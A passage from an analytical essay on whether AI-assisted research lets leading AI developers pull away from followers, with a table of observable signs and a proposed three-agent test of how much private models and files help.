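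There might also be fewer human experts later. Agents are taking over junior work first, and many of today's leaders learned by doing that work. If companies stop hiring beginners, the number of people able to lead a training run could fall even as the number of runs rises. Companies could avoid this by letting beginners direct agents, though it isn't clear that supervising an agent teaches someone as much as fixing a run themselves.

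Followers would fall further behind. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected that to change within a few years, and warned that leaders could then pull away even if the gap in compute stayed the same, because they can run more of the best AIs. If the leader in the example became 50 per cent faster and the follower, starting three months behind, didn't speed up, the lag would grow to six months after one year and ten months after two.

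### What would tell them apart

| Observation | If widely sold models spread the skill | If private models hold the best know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Core teams of strong new models | Small at newcomers too, including some with nobody from a leading company | Small only where staff have the best models |
| Developers within six months of the frontier | More each year | The same number or fewer |
| Wait between a company's first use of a model and its sale | Weeks | Many months |
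| Developers limited to open or older models as assistants | Keep pace | Fall steadily behind |
| Pay for experienced researchers | Falls as buyers find substitutes | Rises for the few who direct research at leading companies |

Public data show no clear sign yet that the leaders are pulling away. The best open model was only about three months behind in December 2026, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for only six weeks before its announcement. But neither figure would reflect a more capable model that a company had kept entirely secret. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which could be an early sign of a widening lead or could just mean that OpenAI solved old problems.

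Small teams are also hard to interpret as evidence, because OpenAI staff already thought in April 2025 that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4. A newcomer's small team would be stronger evidence that skill has spread if it had trained a new model from scratch, without distilling a leading developer's model.

A more direct test would be to give the same post-training tasks to three agents: a publicly available model, the same model with access to a company's private code and records, and the company's best unreleased model. The difference between the first two would show how much the private files help, and the third would show how much buyers lose by having to wait for a release. Outside evaluators working inside a company could run this test and publish only the scores. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that it might be hard to get approval to publish even a few numbers.
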